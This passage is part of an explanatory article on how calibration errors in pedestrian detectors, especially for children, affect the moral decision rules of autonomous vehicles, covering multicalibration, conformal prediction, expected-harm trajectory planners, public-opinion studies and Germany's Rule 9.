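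The team tested the model on randomly placed areas of street photographs. For areas of 1,000 pixels, its calibration error was 7 to 11 percentage points, compared with 99 for two ordinary detectors. The detectors' error probably comes from multiplying their scores for many small patches as if the patches were independent. By that method, 1,000 patches that are each 99.9% likely to be free have only a 37% chance of all being free.

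An average error of 7 percentage points is still large for a car that should brake at a 1% chance of a person, unless the error is much smaller at low probabilities. The new model was also less accurate at ordinary detection, with an average precision of 49 to 55%, compared with 59% for Faster R-CNN. Even so, estimating the probability that a space is empty addresses the problem of people the detector misses, which can't be solved by better calibrating the boxes it reports.

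### Errors that an average conceals

Calibration can also fail for one group without affecting the overall figure. Suppose that, among boxes with a score of 0.80, those labelled "adult" contain a real person 82% of the time and those labelled "child" only 50%. If 6% of the boxes have the "child" label, the overall figure is 0.94 × 82% + 0.06 × 50%, or 80.1%. The score would look almost perfectly calibrated in a test that doesn't separate the labels, although it is 30 percentage points too high for boxes labelled "child".

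An error like this can reverse a decision. Suppose a car has one such box on each side, and its rule treats harm to a child as 1.5 times as bad as the same harm to an adult. The software compares 0.80 × 1.5 = 1.2 for the child with 0.80 for the adult, and steers towards the adult. With the correct probabilities, it would compare 0.50 × 1.5 = 0.75 for the child with 0.82 for the adult, and steer towards the child.

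Scores that are too low for children endanger them more than scores that are too high. Suppose that, among boxes with a score of 0.05, 4% of those labelled "adult" and 20% of those labelled "child" contain a real person. If 6% of the boxes are labelled "child", about 5% of all the boxes contain a real person, so the scores are calibrated overall. But a car that brakes only at scores of 0.09 or higher would not brake for one of these "child" boxes, despite the 20% chance that it contains a real person.

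*Cross-Modal Knowledge Distillation for Acoustic Pedestrian Detection* (2026) reports on software that detects pedestrians by sound. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was about 0.07, which looks respectable, but when it predicted a pedestrian, it was right only about 18% of the time. With two possible answers, the software's confidence in the one it chooses is always at least 50%, so these predictions were overconfident by an average of at least 32 percentage points. The ECE was still low because the software was underconfident when it predicted that nobody was there, and the two errors offset each other within the confidence bins used to calculate it.

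*Correctness Metric Matters* (2026), a study of finding very small figures in infrared drone images, shows that the calibration error depends on whether researchers average over detections or over images. Averaging over detections gives a crowded square far more weight than a road with one person on it.

### Multicalibration

A designer can require scores to be calibrated within every group in a chosen collection, not only on average. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017), call this multicalibration. The groups may overlap, so the collection could include children, people at night, and children at night.

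The algorithm starts with any set of scores and searches for a group and a range of scores where the average score differs from the actual frequency by more than a set tolerance, such as 5 points. It shifts that group's scores in that range by the difference and searches again. In the first example above, it would lower the scores of the "child" boxes from 0.80 to 0.50. The "adult" boxes would stay at 0.80, because their gap of 2 points is within the tolerance. Fixing one group can disturb an overlapping group, so the algorithm may have to correct the same group several times. It eventually stops, because each shift reduces the average squared error by the square of the gap times the share of cases affected, and the squared error can't fall below zero.

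Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that multicalibrated scores exist for any collection of sufficiently large groups. The formula that produces them only needs to be slightly more complex than the definitions of the groups. A carmaker is more likely to lack the data for this than the computing power.

To calibrate for children, engineers need examples with age labels, which several major driving datasets lack. Estimating how often detections in one range of scores are correct, to within 5 percentage points, takes up to about 385 detections. Ten ranges could therefore require 3,850 detections of children, far more than the 591 children in the audit by Li and colleagues. The software must also recognise children on the road, and calibrating the detections it labels "child" won't protect the children it labels "adult".

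Engineers can partly avoid these problems by choosing groups that software can identify easily, such as boxes less than 60 pixels tall or images taken in the dark. This would help children to the extent that their small size causes the errors in their scores. It would not correct errors related to posture or clothing unless some groups were defined by those features.

### Why calibration doesn't equalise error rates

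Even perfect calibration within each group generally leaves the groups with different error rates. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) that this is unavoidable except in special cases. They treat error rates as equal when both groups have the same average score among people for whom the predicted event happens, and also among people for whom it doesn't.

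A few lines of algebra show where the conflict comes from. Suppose the score is the probability that a pedestrian at the kerb will step into the road, and let *b* be the share of a group who do. Let *y* be the average score of those who step out and *x* the average score of those who stay. If the scores are calibrated within the group, their overall average equals *b*:

*b* × *y* + (1 − *b*) × *x* = *b*

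Rearranging gives *x* / (1 − *y*) = *b* / (1 − *b*). If *x* and *y* are the same for children and adults, *b* must be the same too. The conflict therefore disappears if children and adults step out equally often. It also disappears if prediction is perfect, because then *y* is 1 and *x* is 0 for both groups, and the original equation holds for any *b*.

Suppose 20% of children and 5% of adults step out, and those who do have an average score of 60% in both groups. Calibration then requires those who stay to have an average score of 10% for children and 2.1% for adults. The car will tend to have more false alarms about children who stay than about adults who stay.

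Whether that is unfair depends on what a false alarm does to the person. When a car slows down for a child who stays on the kerb, the child loses nothing. In an online age check, a false alarm restricts an adult. Adults in a group with many minors, such as fans of a children's game, would be restricted more often. The conflict is therefore a more serious problem for age checks than for braking.

A rule based on expected harm uses the probability directly, so calibration within groups matters more for it than equal error rates. The theorem applies only to people who have a score, so it doesn't justify the high miss rate for children in pedestrian detection. A manufacturer can detect more of the children it now misses without violating any of the theorem's conditions.

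### Calibrating for the decision

Full calibration means that whenever the software gives a particular set of probabilities, such as 70% adult, 20% child and 10% bicycle, the objects turn out in those proportions. The number of examples needed to ensure this can grow exponentially with the number of classes, so full calibration becomes impractical when there are many classes.

Zhao and colleagues, in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (2021), propose a weaker condition called decision calibration, which requires probabilities to be right only for the decisions people or machines make with them. For a car that can brake or drive on, the estimated harm must equal the actual harm on average across the cases where it drives on, and also across the cases where it brakes. The condition covers a set of possible harm values, so a manufacturer could change how bad it considers a missed person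 without recalibrating, as long as the new value is in the set.

If the number of possible actions is limited, the number of examples needed grows much more slowly, as a polynomial in the number of actions and classes. Zhao and colleagues tested the method on images of skin lesions and on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday pictures, and it led to better decisions than existing methods. However, *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that decision calibration is still computationally inefficient, even with only two actions. This inefficiency should matter less for driving software with a dozen classes than for software with thousands.

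Decision calibration can hide the same group errors as ordinary calibration. Suppose a car drives on whenever its estimated risk is low, and the estimate in those cases averages 1%. If the real risk is 0.8% for adults and 4% for children, and 6% of the cases involve children, the actual average is also about 1%. The decisions meet the calibration condition, yet the risk to children is four times the average estimate. To prevent this, a manufacturer would have to apply the condition to each group separately, which would again require knowing who is a child.

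### Darkness, fog and new cities

All these methods learn from past examples, and a car will meet conditions that those examples don't cover. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites a 2019 comparison in which accuracy and calibration both got worse as the data became less like the networks' training data.

Beemelmanns and colleagues measured this for PETR, the camera-based detector. They calibrated it on ordinary data, then tested it on similar data and on artificially corrupted images. In a separate experiment, they trained and calibrated it on scenes from Boston and tested it on scenes from Singapore. Their own method estimates how much each detected object differs from the training data and adjusts the confidence accordingly.

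| Test | Uncalibrated | Isotonic regression | Their method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar data | 8.6% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Corrupted images | 13.0% | 7.4% | 7.2% |
| Boston to Singapore | 10.1% | 5.1% | 3.6% |

Beemelmanns and colleagues found that isotonic regression still removed more than 40% of the error on corrupted images and about half of it in Singapore, although they describe standard calibration as failing under such changes. The new method helped noticeably in Singapore but only slightly with corrupted images. These figures are averages over ten object classes, so the error for pedestrians could be larger or smaller.

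However, calibrating on the wrong data can increase error. When Kuzucu and colleagues fitted isotonic regression to a different photo collection, D-DETR's error rose from 12.8% to 14.2%. With suitable data, the same method had reduced it to 1.3%.

The results for artificial fog show the difference between calibration and detection. After calibration, D-DETR's average calibration error was 9.0% on clear street photographs and 10.0% on foggy ones, so its confidence was about as reliable in fog. But a broader measure of error, which also counts missed objects, false alarms and badly placed boxes, rose from 56.8% to 69.5%, and an engineer who monitored only calibration would have seen little sign of that increase.

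Thresholds chosen in daylight are also unreliable at night. Taylor and colleagues set a detector's threshold on clear days so that it would miss at most 20% of objects on average, but at night it missed 28 to 36%. New thresholds for night-time images brought the miss rate back to the target but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image, too many for a car to brake for each one.

In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors only on clear daytime scenes. Detection performance fell by up to 62.9% at night. The YOLO models' confidence matched their accuracy best, which suggests that the choice of detector affects calibration as well as accuracy. The clear and bad-weather images came from different datasets, so different cameras or streets may explain part of the decline.

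Recalibrating a detector for new conditions requires labelled examples from those conditions. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors in unfamiliar settings, also reports that calibration errors can vary with an object's class, its size and the region of the image. A single correction for night-time images might therefore leave small, distant figures with the wrong confidence scores.

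### The stated confidence of vision-language models

Developers who can't see a vision-language model's internal probabilities may have only the confidence it states in its written output. For some small models, this figure is nearly useless. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) gave two models 100 photographs of food, each with four possible names, and degraded the pictures in six ways. The average stated confidence of one model, Qwen2-VL-2B, was 87 to 90% in every condition. In severe darkness, its accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, but its average stated confidence was still 87%.

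The probabilities the model assigned internally to the words of its answer were much more useful. They separated right answers from wrong ones well in most conditions, but were little better than chance in severe darkness. The model was slightly underconfident on clear pictures, so Ferdous's temperature scaling raised its confidence. In severe darkness, this increased the calibration error from 65 to 76 points. Ferdous recommends checking image quality before giving the image to the model, which would catch this failure where a confidence threshold would miss it.

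Ferdous cites an earlier study that found GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus overconfident on degraded images. Developers have since replaced all three models, so the result may not apply to their successors.

*VL-Calibration* (2026) makes a model's stated confidence more accurate by training it to report separately how sure it is of what it sees and how sure it is of its reasoning. The method then combines the two figures using their harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower one. A model that is 30% sure of what it sees and 90% sure of its reasoning would have a combined confidence of 45%. A moral rule would do better to use the 30% directly, because it depends on the probability that a person is there.

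The separate figures may not measure what they appear to measure. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) tested this training on versions of Qwen3-VL with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The training lowered their ECE but did not tie their stated confidence more closely to what they had seen and reasoned in each case, and the link was weakest for vision. A model can apparently learn how often it is right without learning to recognise which images it has misread.

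These models are far smaller than the leading ones, which may do better. A developer who wants to use a larger model's stated confidence in a moral rule should test that confidence on scenes with pedestrians in the dark or behind parked cars, and report the results for children separately. The developer should also include scenes where the model reports nobody, and ask it for the probability that someone is there.

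## Rules that carry uncertainty into the decision

A system that keeps its probabilities until it chooses an action can weigh a 30% chance of hitting a person against a smaller but certain harm. This comparison is impossible if the system has already replaced the 30% with the label "not a person". Researchers have proposed keeping the uncertainty as a single probability, a range of probabilities or a set of possible labels. These methods all still depend on perception, but they fail in different cases.

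### One choice under four rules

Suppose a car must choose between two paths. On path A, it will hit an object that has a 30% chance of being a person. The harm is 1 if it is a person and 0 if it isn't. Path B will certainly cause a harm of 0.2 to the car's passenger.

A rule that uses the more likely label selects path A, because it treats the object as harmless to hit. A rule that minimises expected harm selects B, because the expected harm is 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 for A and 0.2 for B. The two paths are equally bad when the probability of a person is 20%. If the true probability is 15%, A was the better path, but the label rule selected it only by luck, because it doesn't compare expected harms.

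Designers may know the probability only roughly. Suppose that 8 of the 32 test objects that looked like this one were people. That is 25%, but with so few cases a 95% confidence interval runs from about 10% to 40%. A worst-case rule selects the path with the lower maximum expected harm, which is B (0.2, compared with 0.4 for A).

A regret rule instead compares choices by how much worse each could be than the best one available. Taking A causes 0.2 more expected harm than taking B if the true probability is 40%, while taking B causes 0.1 more than taking A if it is 10%. Minimising the greatest regret therefore also selects B.

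The worst-case and regret rules agree here, but not for every range.

| Possible probability of a person | Worst case on A | Worst-case rule takes | Greatest regret, A | Greatest regret, B | Regret rule takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 40% | 0.40 | B | 0.20 | 0.10 | B |
| 5% to 30% | 0.30 | B | 0.10 | 0.15 | A |
| 5% to 18% | 0.18 | A | 0 | 0.15 | A |
| 0% to 100% | 1.00 | B | 0.80 | 0.20 | B |

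The worst-case rule uses only the top of the range, while the regret rule uses both ends and, in this example, selects A whenever the midpoint is below 20%. If the probabilities are as likely to be too high as too low, the regret rule should cause less harm over many encounters. The worst-case rule is easier to defend when the errors are mostly in one direction, for example when a detector's scores are too low for children.

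### Planning a path by expected harm

In 2014, Goodall proposed multiplying the severity of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Goodall thought the hardest technical part would be estimating the outcomes and their probabilities, and the hardest moral part would be putting numbers on severity. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp turned the idea into working software in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022). They built on a 2021 paper in which they and two co-authors had argued for treating driving ethics as a matter of risk. A journal published the algorithm in 2023.

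At each time step, the software generates many possible paths and calculates the risk each one poses to every detected road user. It sorts the paths into categories by whether they meet its requirements, including a limit on acceptable risk, then picks the path with the lowest cost-function value from the best available category. It can choose a path above the risk limit, such as a tight overtake past a cyclist, only if no path is in a better category.

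The risk to a person is the probability of a collision multiplied by the estimated harm. To estimate harm, the software first calculates how abruptly the collision would change each party's speed. For parties A and B with masses *m*, speeds *v* and an angle α between their directions of travel, the change for A is

Δv(A) = *m*(B) / (*m*(A) + *m*(B)) × √(*v*(A)² + *v*(B)² − 2 × *v*(A) × *v*(B) × cos α)

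If a 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 metres per second hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian, the pedestrian's speed changes by 9.5 metres per second and the car's by only 0.5. A curve fitted to US crash records then converts the speed change and the point of impact into a harm between 0 and 1, based on the probability of serious injury. There are separate curves for people inside and outside vehicles. The team deliberately left out age and gender, so the software doesn't have to recognise a child.

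The cost of a path combines several ethical principles. The Bayes principle minimises average risk, the equality principle minimises the differences between people's risks, and the maximin principle minimises the greatest possible harm, however unlikely. The table applies them to the two-path example, counting the object and the passenger as the only road users.

| Principle | Path A, 30% chance of a person | Path A, 15% chance | Path B |
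|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.10 |
| Equality | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Maximin | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |

At 30%, all three principles favour B. At 15%, Bayes and equality favour A, but maximin still favours B. If the three have equal weights, B has the lower total, 0.5 against 1.225, and it would still be lower if the chance of a person were 1%. Geisslinger and colleagues include an exponent to soften the maximin term, but it has no effect on a harm of 1, because 1 raised to any power is 1.

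This supports a 2023 criticism by the philosophers Kirchmair and Paulo that the principles were taken out of context and can directly oppose each other, as summarised in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026). A weighted sum settles such conflicts, but somebody has to choose the weights. Geisslinger and colleagues leave that choice to society and use equal weights only as an example.

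A further principle, responsibility, gives less weight to the risk faced by people who create danger, for example by breaking a traffic rule. Applying it requires another judgement that depends on perception. Geisslinger and colleagues concede that a pedestrian who runs into the road may be careless or may be fleeing from an attacker, and that software has limited information about such things. A more common case is a small child who runs out after a ball, and the software would have to recognise that the pedestrian is a child to excuse them.

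The team compared the ethical planner with a selfish one, which minimised only its own car's risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk. In 2,000 simulated scenarios, the ethical planner exposed other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, to much less risk than the selfish one did, with a smaller increase in risk to the car. This comparison covers the 100 highest risks for each group. However, the harm that simulated collisions caused to other road users as a whole was similar under the two planners, though collisions were few. The team left the responsibility principle out of the test because the simulated traffic did not react to the car.

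The Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2023) described the work as the first ethical algorithm to distribute risk fairly instead of making either/or choices. But the algorithm assigns probabilities only to where detected people will go. It treats their existence as certain and leaves anyone the detector misses out of its calculations. A simple extension would be to multiply each risk by the probability that the person exists, which would let the software handle an object like the one on path A.

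### Risk from other road users' perspectives

Two road users can face different risks from the same manoeuvre. If a car overtakes through another driver's blind spot, its software may have both vehicles' exact positions, while the other driver doesn't know the car is there. Tolksdorf and colleagues argue that a planner should therefore also estimate the risk as each of the other road users would see it.

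Their planner can minimise any of three costs. The egoistic cost uses the risks from the car's perspective, the altruistic cost uses the risks from the others' perspectives, and the collective cost is the average of the two. The planner estimates another driver's perspective by assuming that this driver expects the car to follow its planned path, but with some uncertainty.

The team ran 683 simulated scenarios, most of them at T-junctions. Compared with egoistic planning, collective planning raised the car's own risk by 7.5 to 8.7% and lowered the risk to each other road user by 8.4 to 22.3%. Altruistic planning had the worst overall result because it put the car at much higher risk without consistently making other road users much safer than collective planning did.

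The planner's behaviour also changed with the other drivers' uncertainty. In one merging scenario, the car accelerated into a narrow gap when other drivers could predict its behaviour well. When they were less certain, it slowed down and merged into a larger gap behind the next vehicle.

These percentages are Tolksdorf and colleagues' own estimates of risk, not counts of collisions, and a planner that minimises estimated risk will naturally score well on it. The researchers also set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand at three levels, because models that estimate it are still at an early stage. Even the ordinary model they used to predict the vehicles' movements often gave overconfident or physically impossible forecasts, and they replaced those with a simpler calculation.

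On a real street, collective planning would require the car to estimate whether a pedestrian has noticed it, which is harder than detecting the pedestrian. A wrong estimate could be dangerous, because the planner drives more assertively when it treats others as able to predict what the car will do. If it wrongly treated a child as having seen the car coming, it might leave the child less room than an egoistic planner would.

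### Sets of possible labels

Conformal prediction replaces a single label with a set of labels that has a stated chance of containing the right one. As *SafePath* (2025) explains, the method needs labelled examples, called the calibration set, and a score for how unusual a label is for a given input. A simple score is one minus the probability the software gave to the label. The method calculates this score for the correct label of every example and picks a cut-off that most scores don't exceed. For a new object, the set of possible labels contains every label whose score is at or below the cut-off.

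The guarantee follows from how scores are ranked. If a new score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order among *n* earlier scores, the chance that it is no greater than the *k*th smallest of them is *k*/(*n* + 1) (*Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation*, 2025). With 99 examples, using the 90th smallest score as the cut-off gives a set that contains the true label 90% of the time, however badly calibrated the original probabilities are.

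Suppose the cut-off is 0.75, so the set includes any label with a probability of at least 25%. For the object on path A, the set is "person" and "not a person". If the car assumes the most harmful label in the set is correct, it compares a harm of 1 on path A with 0.2 on path B and takes B. If the software had put the chance of a person at 15%, the set would have contained only "not a person", and the car would have taken A.

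*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025) proves that acting on the worst member of the set is the right policy for a cautious decision-maker who has only the set and its coverage guarantee. If the set contains the truth at least 90% of the time, the harm will exceed the worst case in the set at most 10% of the time. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) adds that the result holds whenever the permitted error rate is at most one half. According to *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026), a suitably designed set keeps all the information such a decision-maker needs, and conformal prediction can provide the coverage from data alone.

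The proof doesn't make the policy right for everybody. Whenever "person" is in the set, the policy responds the same way whether the chance of a person is 26% or 99%. If the designer demands 99% coverage, the cut-off might rise to 0.98, and the car would harm its passenger for certain to avoid a 2% chance of hitting someone. Its expected harm would be 0.2 instead of 0.02.

The opposite failure occurs when the truth lies outside the set. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) tested this with a recent detector, YOLO11, on street images from BDD100K. The software had to detect whether a person or vehicle was close ahead and whether vehicles were close on the left or right, then choose a manoeuvre. Once the permitted error rate passed about 3%, the losses from planning for the worst case in the set began to rise. Losses remained stable under a rule that also accounts for the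 harm that could occur if the truth lies outside the set.

In the two-path example, if the set contains only "not a person" and has 90% coverage, the chance of a person is at most 10%. The expected harm on path A is then at most 0.1, which is below 0.2, so the car can take A. With 70% coverage, the upper bound would be 0.3 and the car should take B, even though the worst member of the set would still be harmless.

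Another advantage of the test is that its labels describe regions of the street instead of detected objects. Conformal prediction can't produce a set of labels for a person the detector didn't draw a box around, but it can produce one for whether the space ahead is occupied.

#### Small groups and unfamiliar streets

The usual coverage guarantee for prediction sets is an average over everyone. If 3% of the people are children, a method could cover 92% of adults and only 25% of children and still reach 90% overall. Acting on the worst-case label in each set would then fail to protect most children, because their sets would usually omit the true label, "child".

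Engineers can calculate a separate cut-off for children if they have enough examples. Under the ranking formula, the highest coverage that *n* examples can guarantee with a finite cut-off is *n*/(*n* + 1). A 99% guarantee therefore needs at least 99 examples of children, and a 99.9% guarantee needs at least 999, more than the 591 children whom Li and colleagues labelled. As with multicalibration, the car would also have to recognise children to apply their cut-off, unless engineers defined the groups by something easier to recognise, such as box size.

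The ranking argument also assumes that new cases resemble the calibration set. It fails if engineers calibrate the method by day and the car drives at night. The car can also cause such a change, because pedestrians move differently when a vehicle approaches them. Methods for robots in crowds therefore alternate between planning a path and recalculating how people might respond to it. Conformal methods are also used to choose among routes proposed by a language model, as in *SafePath*, and to avoid moving obstacles, as in *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (2025). Any safety proofs these planners offer are reliable only to the extent that the calibration data match conditions on the street.

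### Training with unreliable group labels

Designers can also prepare for wrong labels earlier, when they train the model. They might require a detector to find at least 95% of children, but check this with age labels that are sometimes wrong. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups*, calculated how far a model that meets such a requirement on the noisy labels can fall short of it on the true ones.

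Suppose there are as many "child" labels as children, but 20% of the children are labelled "adult". The detector finds 95% of the people labelled as children. In the worst case, the 5% it misses are all children, and it also misses every child labelled "adult", so it finds only 75% of actual children. Wang and colleagues prove that the gap between these two rates can't exceed the share of the group that is mislabelled, here 20 percentage points, as long as the mistakes leave the size of the group unchanged.

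That condition matters for children because there are so few of them. In the earlier example, the software recognised 90% of children but also labelled 5% of adults as children, and only about 35% of the people labelled "child" were children. The labelled group was more than twice as large as the group of real children, so 5% of it equals about 13% of the real children. In the worst case, the detector misses that many children, plus the 10% with the wrong label, and finds only about 77%. This is 18 points short of 95%, although only 10% of children have the wrong label.

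Wang and colleagues propose two remedies. Distributionally robust optimisation trains the model to meet the requirement for every group that differs from the labelled one by no more than a set amount. Soft group assignment uses a small set of examples with both true and unreliable labels to estimate how often each kind of mistake occurs. It then gives each person a probability of belonging to each group and trains the model against the least favourable probabilities that fit the evidence.

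The team tested both methods on 48,842 US census records, where the model predicted income and the groups were based on race, and on 30,000 Taiwanese credit card records, with groups based on education. They scrambled 10 to 50% of the group labels. Both methods met the fairness requirements for the true groups on average at every noise level, while a model that treated the labels as correct violated these requirements more as the noise increased.

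The protection increased prediction errors, particularly with distributionally robust optimisation. The increase came more from uncertainty about people's groups than from the fairness requirement. When Wang and colleagues gave the model the true groups of the people in the census data, meeting the requirement raised its error rate only from 14.5% to 14.6%.

The study scrambled group labels at random, whereas a real age classifier would make more mistakes with tall children, dark images and distant people. A model that predicted "no" for everybody also satisfied the study's fairness requirements perfectly, so a requirement for pedestrian detection should limit each group's miss rate as well as the gap between groups. Even then, robust training improves a detector's performance over many streets but can't establish whether the figure on path A is a person.

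### Slowing down and looking again

A car can sometimes delay choosing between A and B. If it could first identify the object with certainty, it would take B in the 30% of cases where the object is a person and A in the rest. Its expected harm would be 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, compared with 0.2 for taking B immediately. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if the delay adds less than 0.14 to the expected harm.

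A real second look is less reliable. The table shows its value at three levels of accuracy, assuming its errors are independent of the first look's.

| Chance of recognising a person | Chance of a false alarm | Expected harm after looking | Value of the look |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.098 | 0.102 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.20 | 0 |

The look in the last row is better than guessing, but the car would take B whatever the result. Detecting no person would lower the probability only from 30% to 22%, still above the 20% at which the paths are equal. Looking again is useful only if the result could change the action, so another image from the same camera, with the same van in the way, may not justify any delay.

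Slowing down gives a car more time to decide and makes a collision less harmful. Suppose the object is 30 metres ahead and the car can brake at 8 metres per second squared. At 50 km/h it needs about 12 metres to stop, which leaves 18 metres, or 1.3 seconds, before it must begin to brake. At 30 km/h it needs about 4 metres to stop and has 3.1 seconds before it must brake. A car that slows down as soon as its perception is uncertain can take several more images before it has to decide whether to stop.

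Once a car has passed the last point at which it could stop in time, waiting for more information increases the risk of harm, so the car has to act on its current probability estimates. Uber's software in Tempe spent one second checking the hazard when only 1.2 seconds remained before impact. The same check might have been reasonable several seconds earlier.

The same limit applies to handing the decision to a human. Goodall cites American road design guidance that allows drivers 200 to 400 metres at 100 km/h, or 7 to 14 seconds, to notice and respond to an unusual situation. Those are upper-end figures for complex situations, but crashes can develop with far less warning. Goodall concludes that the computer will probably have to keep control. Abstaining is more realistic for an online age check, where a company can ask for another document and the user can wait.

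### Frozen cars and inherited errors

Critics can object that a worst-case rule will stop a car from moving at all, because serious harm is possible on every path. Robotics researchers call this the freezing robot problem, and Geisslinger and colleagues cite it as a reason to accept some risk of collision. The problem is worst for rules that ignore probability, such as maximin or acting on the worst member of a set. A rule that uses a range of probabilities is less likely to freeze the car. If the chance that a person is on path A is at most 0.1%, the worst expected harm on that path is 0.001 times the harm of hitting a person, so the car has no reason to harm its passenger to avoid it.

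Designers can also count the harm of stopping. A stationary car on a motorway may cause a rear-end collision, so the rule should compare standing still with the other paths. Geisslinger and colleagues' planner instead avoids deadlock by taking the least risky path when none is below its risk limit.

The simulations by Tolksdorf and colleagues suggest that considering other people's risk needn't slow a car much. At T-junctions, the car travelled an average of 52.3 metres with egoistic planning and 51.7 to 52.0 metres with collective planning. When it merged into traffic and other road users could predict it well, it travelled slightly farther with collective than with egoistic planning. Altruistic planning slowed the car more at the junctions, where the distance fell to 46.4 metres when other road users were very uncertain.

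Every calibration error carries into the calculation of expected harm, which is another objection to using it, but not every error changes the decision. In the two-path example, software that reports 30% when the truth is 60% still takes the right path, because both figures are above 20%. If it reports 30% when the truth is 15%, it takes the wrong path, with an expected harm of 0.2 instead of 0.15. An error changes the decision only when the reported and true figures fall on opposite sides of the point where the paths are equal, and it adds little expected harm when the true figure is close to that point.

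Errors can still do a lot of harm when one outcome is much worse than the other. If the detector reports a 5% chance of a person and the true chance is 90%, the car takes path A and causes 0.7 more expected harm than necessary. A label rule would lead to the same mistake, so a better response than going back to labels is to use a range that reflects how wrong the detector has been in similar conditions, and to widen it at night or in fog.

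### How people judge uncertain choices

Studies that include probabilities find different public opinions from the Moral Machine experiment, in which every outcome was certain. *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?* (Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues, 2019) asked 1,638 people about a car that could either brake in its lane, possibly hitting a pedestrian, or swerve, possibly hitting a bystander on the sidewalk.

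In the first experiment, the chance of hitting the pedestrian was 20%, 50% or 80%. The chance of hitting the bystander was either 50% or unknown because the car's systems couldn't estimate it. According to *To crash or swerve?* (2018), a press release from the Society for Risk Analysis, more than 85% of participants wanted the car to stay in its lane, and about 70% still did when the bystander's risk was unknown. Nobody chose to swerve when the pedestrian's risk was 20% and the bystander's was 50%.

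Participants' judgements depended considerably on the probabilities when they knew them, and less when the bystander's risk was unknown. But participants also regarded braking in the lane as a reasonable default, even when swerving had lower expected harm. A rule based only on expected harm would therefore sometimes contradict their judgements. Braking in the lane also has the practical advantage that the car doesn't need to detect whether anyone is on the sidewalk.

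The second experiment tested whether learning the outcome changed people's judgements. When the car had stayed in its lane, judgements were the same whether or not it had hit someone. When it had swerved, about 40% preferred swerving if nobody was hit, but fewer than 20% did if someone was. If a car hits someone, its manufacturer can therefore expect more blame if the car swerved on good evidence than if it braked.

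*Autonomous vehicles and moral judgments under risk* (Krügel and Uhl, 2022) examined how people weigh the number of potential victims against the probability of harm. Krügel's doctoral dissertation, *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (2024), summarises the three studies, which involved 1,011 Americans. In a standard trolley problem, 92% would sacrifice one person to save five. When the five had a 1% chance of escaping by themselves, 91% still would.

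As the five people's chance of escaping rose, fewer participants were willing to sacrifice the one. When that chance was 80%, 49% were still willing. Either choice then meant one expected death (5 × 0.2 = 1), so people who minimise expected deaths would probably split evenly. But support had already fallen at 20% and 50%, when sacrificing the one still meant fewer expected deaths, so some participants must have used another rule.

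Answers hardly changed in a more realistic version, in which a car without passengers had to pass close to either one road worker or five. The risk to the single worker was 1%, and the risk to the five ranged from 0.2% to 1%. When both risks were 1%, 90% of participants put the single worker at risk. The similarity in answers counts against the claim that we can learn nothing about how people judge small risks from how they judge certain deaths.

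Krügel's dissertation also describes a later study in which 1,807 people in Germany moved an on-screen self-driving car sideways between two other road users. The midpoint minimised the chance of any collision. Participants placed the car closer to the vehicle with fewer passengers, accepting a higher chance of a collision to make a severe one less likely. They did this even when they imagined themselves inside the self-driving car.

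In *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, Krügel and Uhl (2025) also found that, among almost 11,000 people in eight countries, the vast majority in every country weighed probability against severity. Preferences differed little between countries. This agreement is a stronger basis for a common rule than the Moral Machine results, where the preference for sparing the young varied widely.

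The participants still had better information than a car does. In the German study, bars on the screen showed the collision probabilities, and participants knew exactly how many people were in each vehicle. Only one condition in these experiments, in which Meder and colleagues withheld the bystander's risk, resembles the situation of a car whose risk estimates are unreliable. In that condition, most people wanted the car to brake and stay in its lane.

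## Rules that ignore personal traits or protect people in doubt

Two kinds of moral rule depend less on accurate perception than a calculation of expected harm does. An attribute-blind rule ignores personal traits such as age, so a wrong age label can't change the decision. A protective default requires the system to err toward protecting a person when it is unsure how to classify them. For example, a car might give anyone who could be a child as much room as it gives a child. Neither kind of rule helps a person the system fails to detect.

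### Germany's Rule 9

The best-known rule that ignores personal traits is Rule 9 of a German government commission's *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving Report* (2017), which covers accidents that a car can no longer avoid. It prohibits "any distinction based on personal features", including age, gender, and physical or mental constitution. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, though general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". Under the same rule, people who create traffic risks must not sacrifice people who are not involved.

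The number of people in a group isn't a personal feature, so Rule 9 doesn't clearly exclude "harm the fewest people". The Ethics Commission reasons that when engineers write the software, nobody knows who will be in a given crash, so minimising the number of victims is in everyone's interest as long as it reduces the risk to every road user equally. The report compares this to vaccination, which makes everyone safer but harms a few people nobody can identify beforehand. In TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, a commission member contrasts such software with shooting down a hijacked plane, which Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has ruled out even to save more people on the ground. In that case, the state would be choosing to kill particular people, the passengers.

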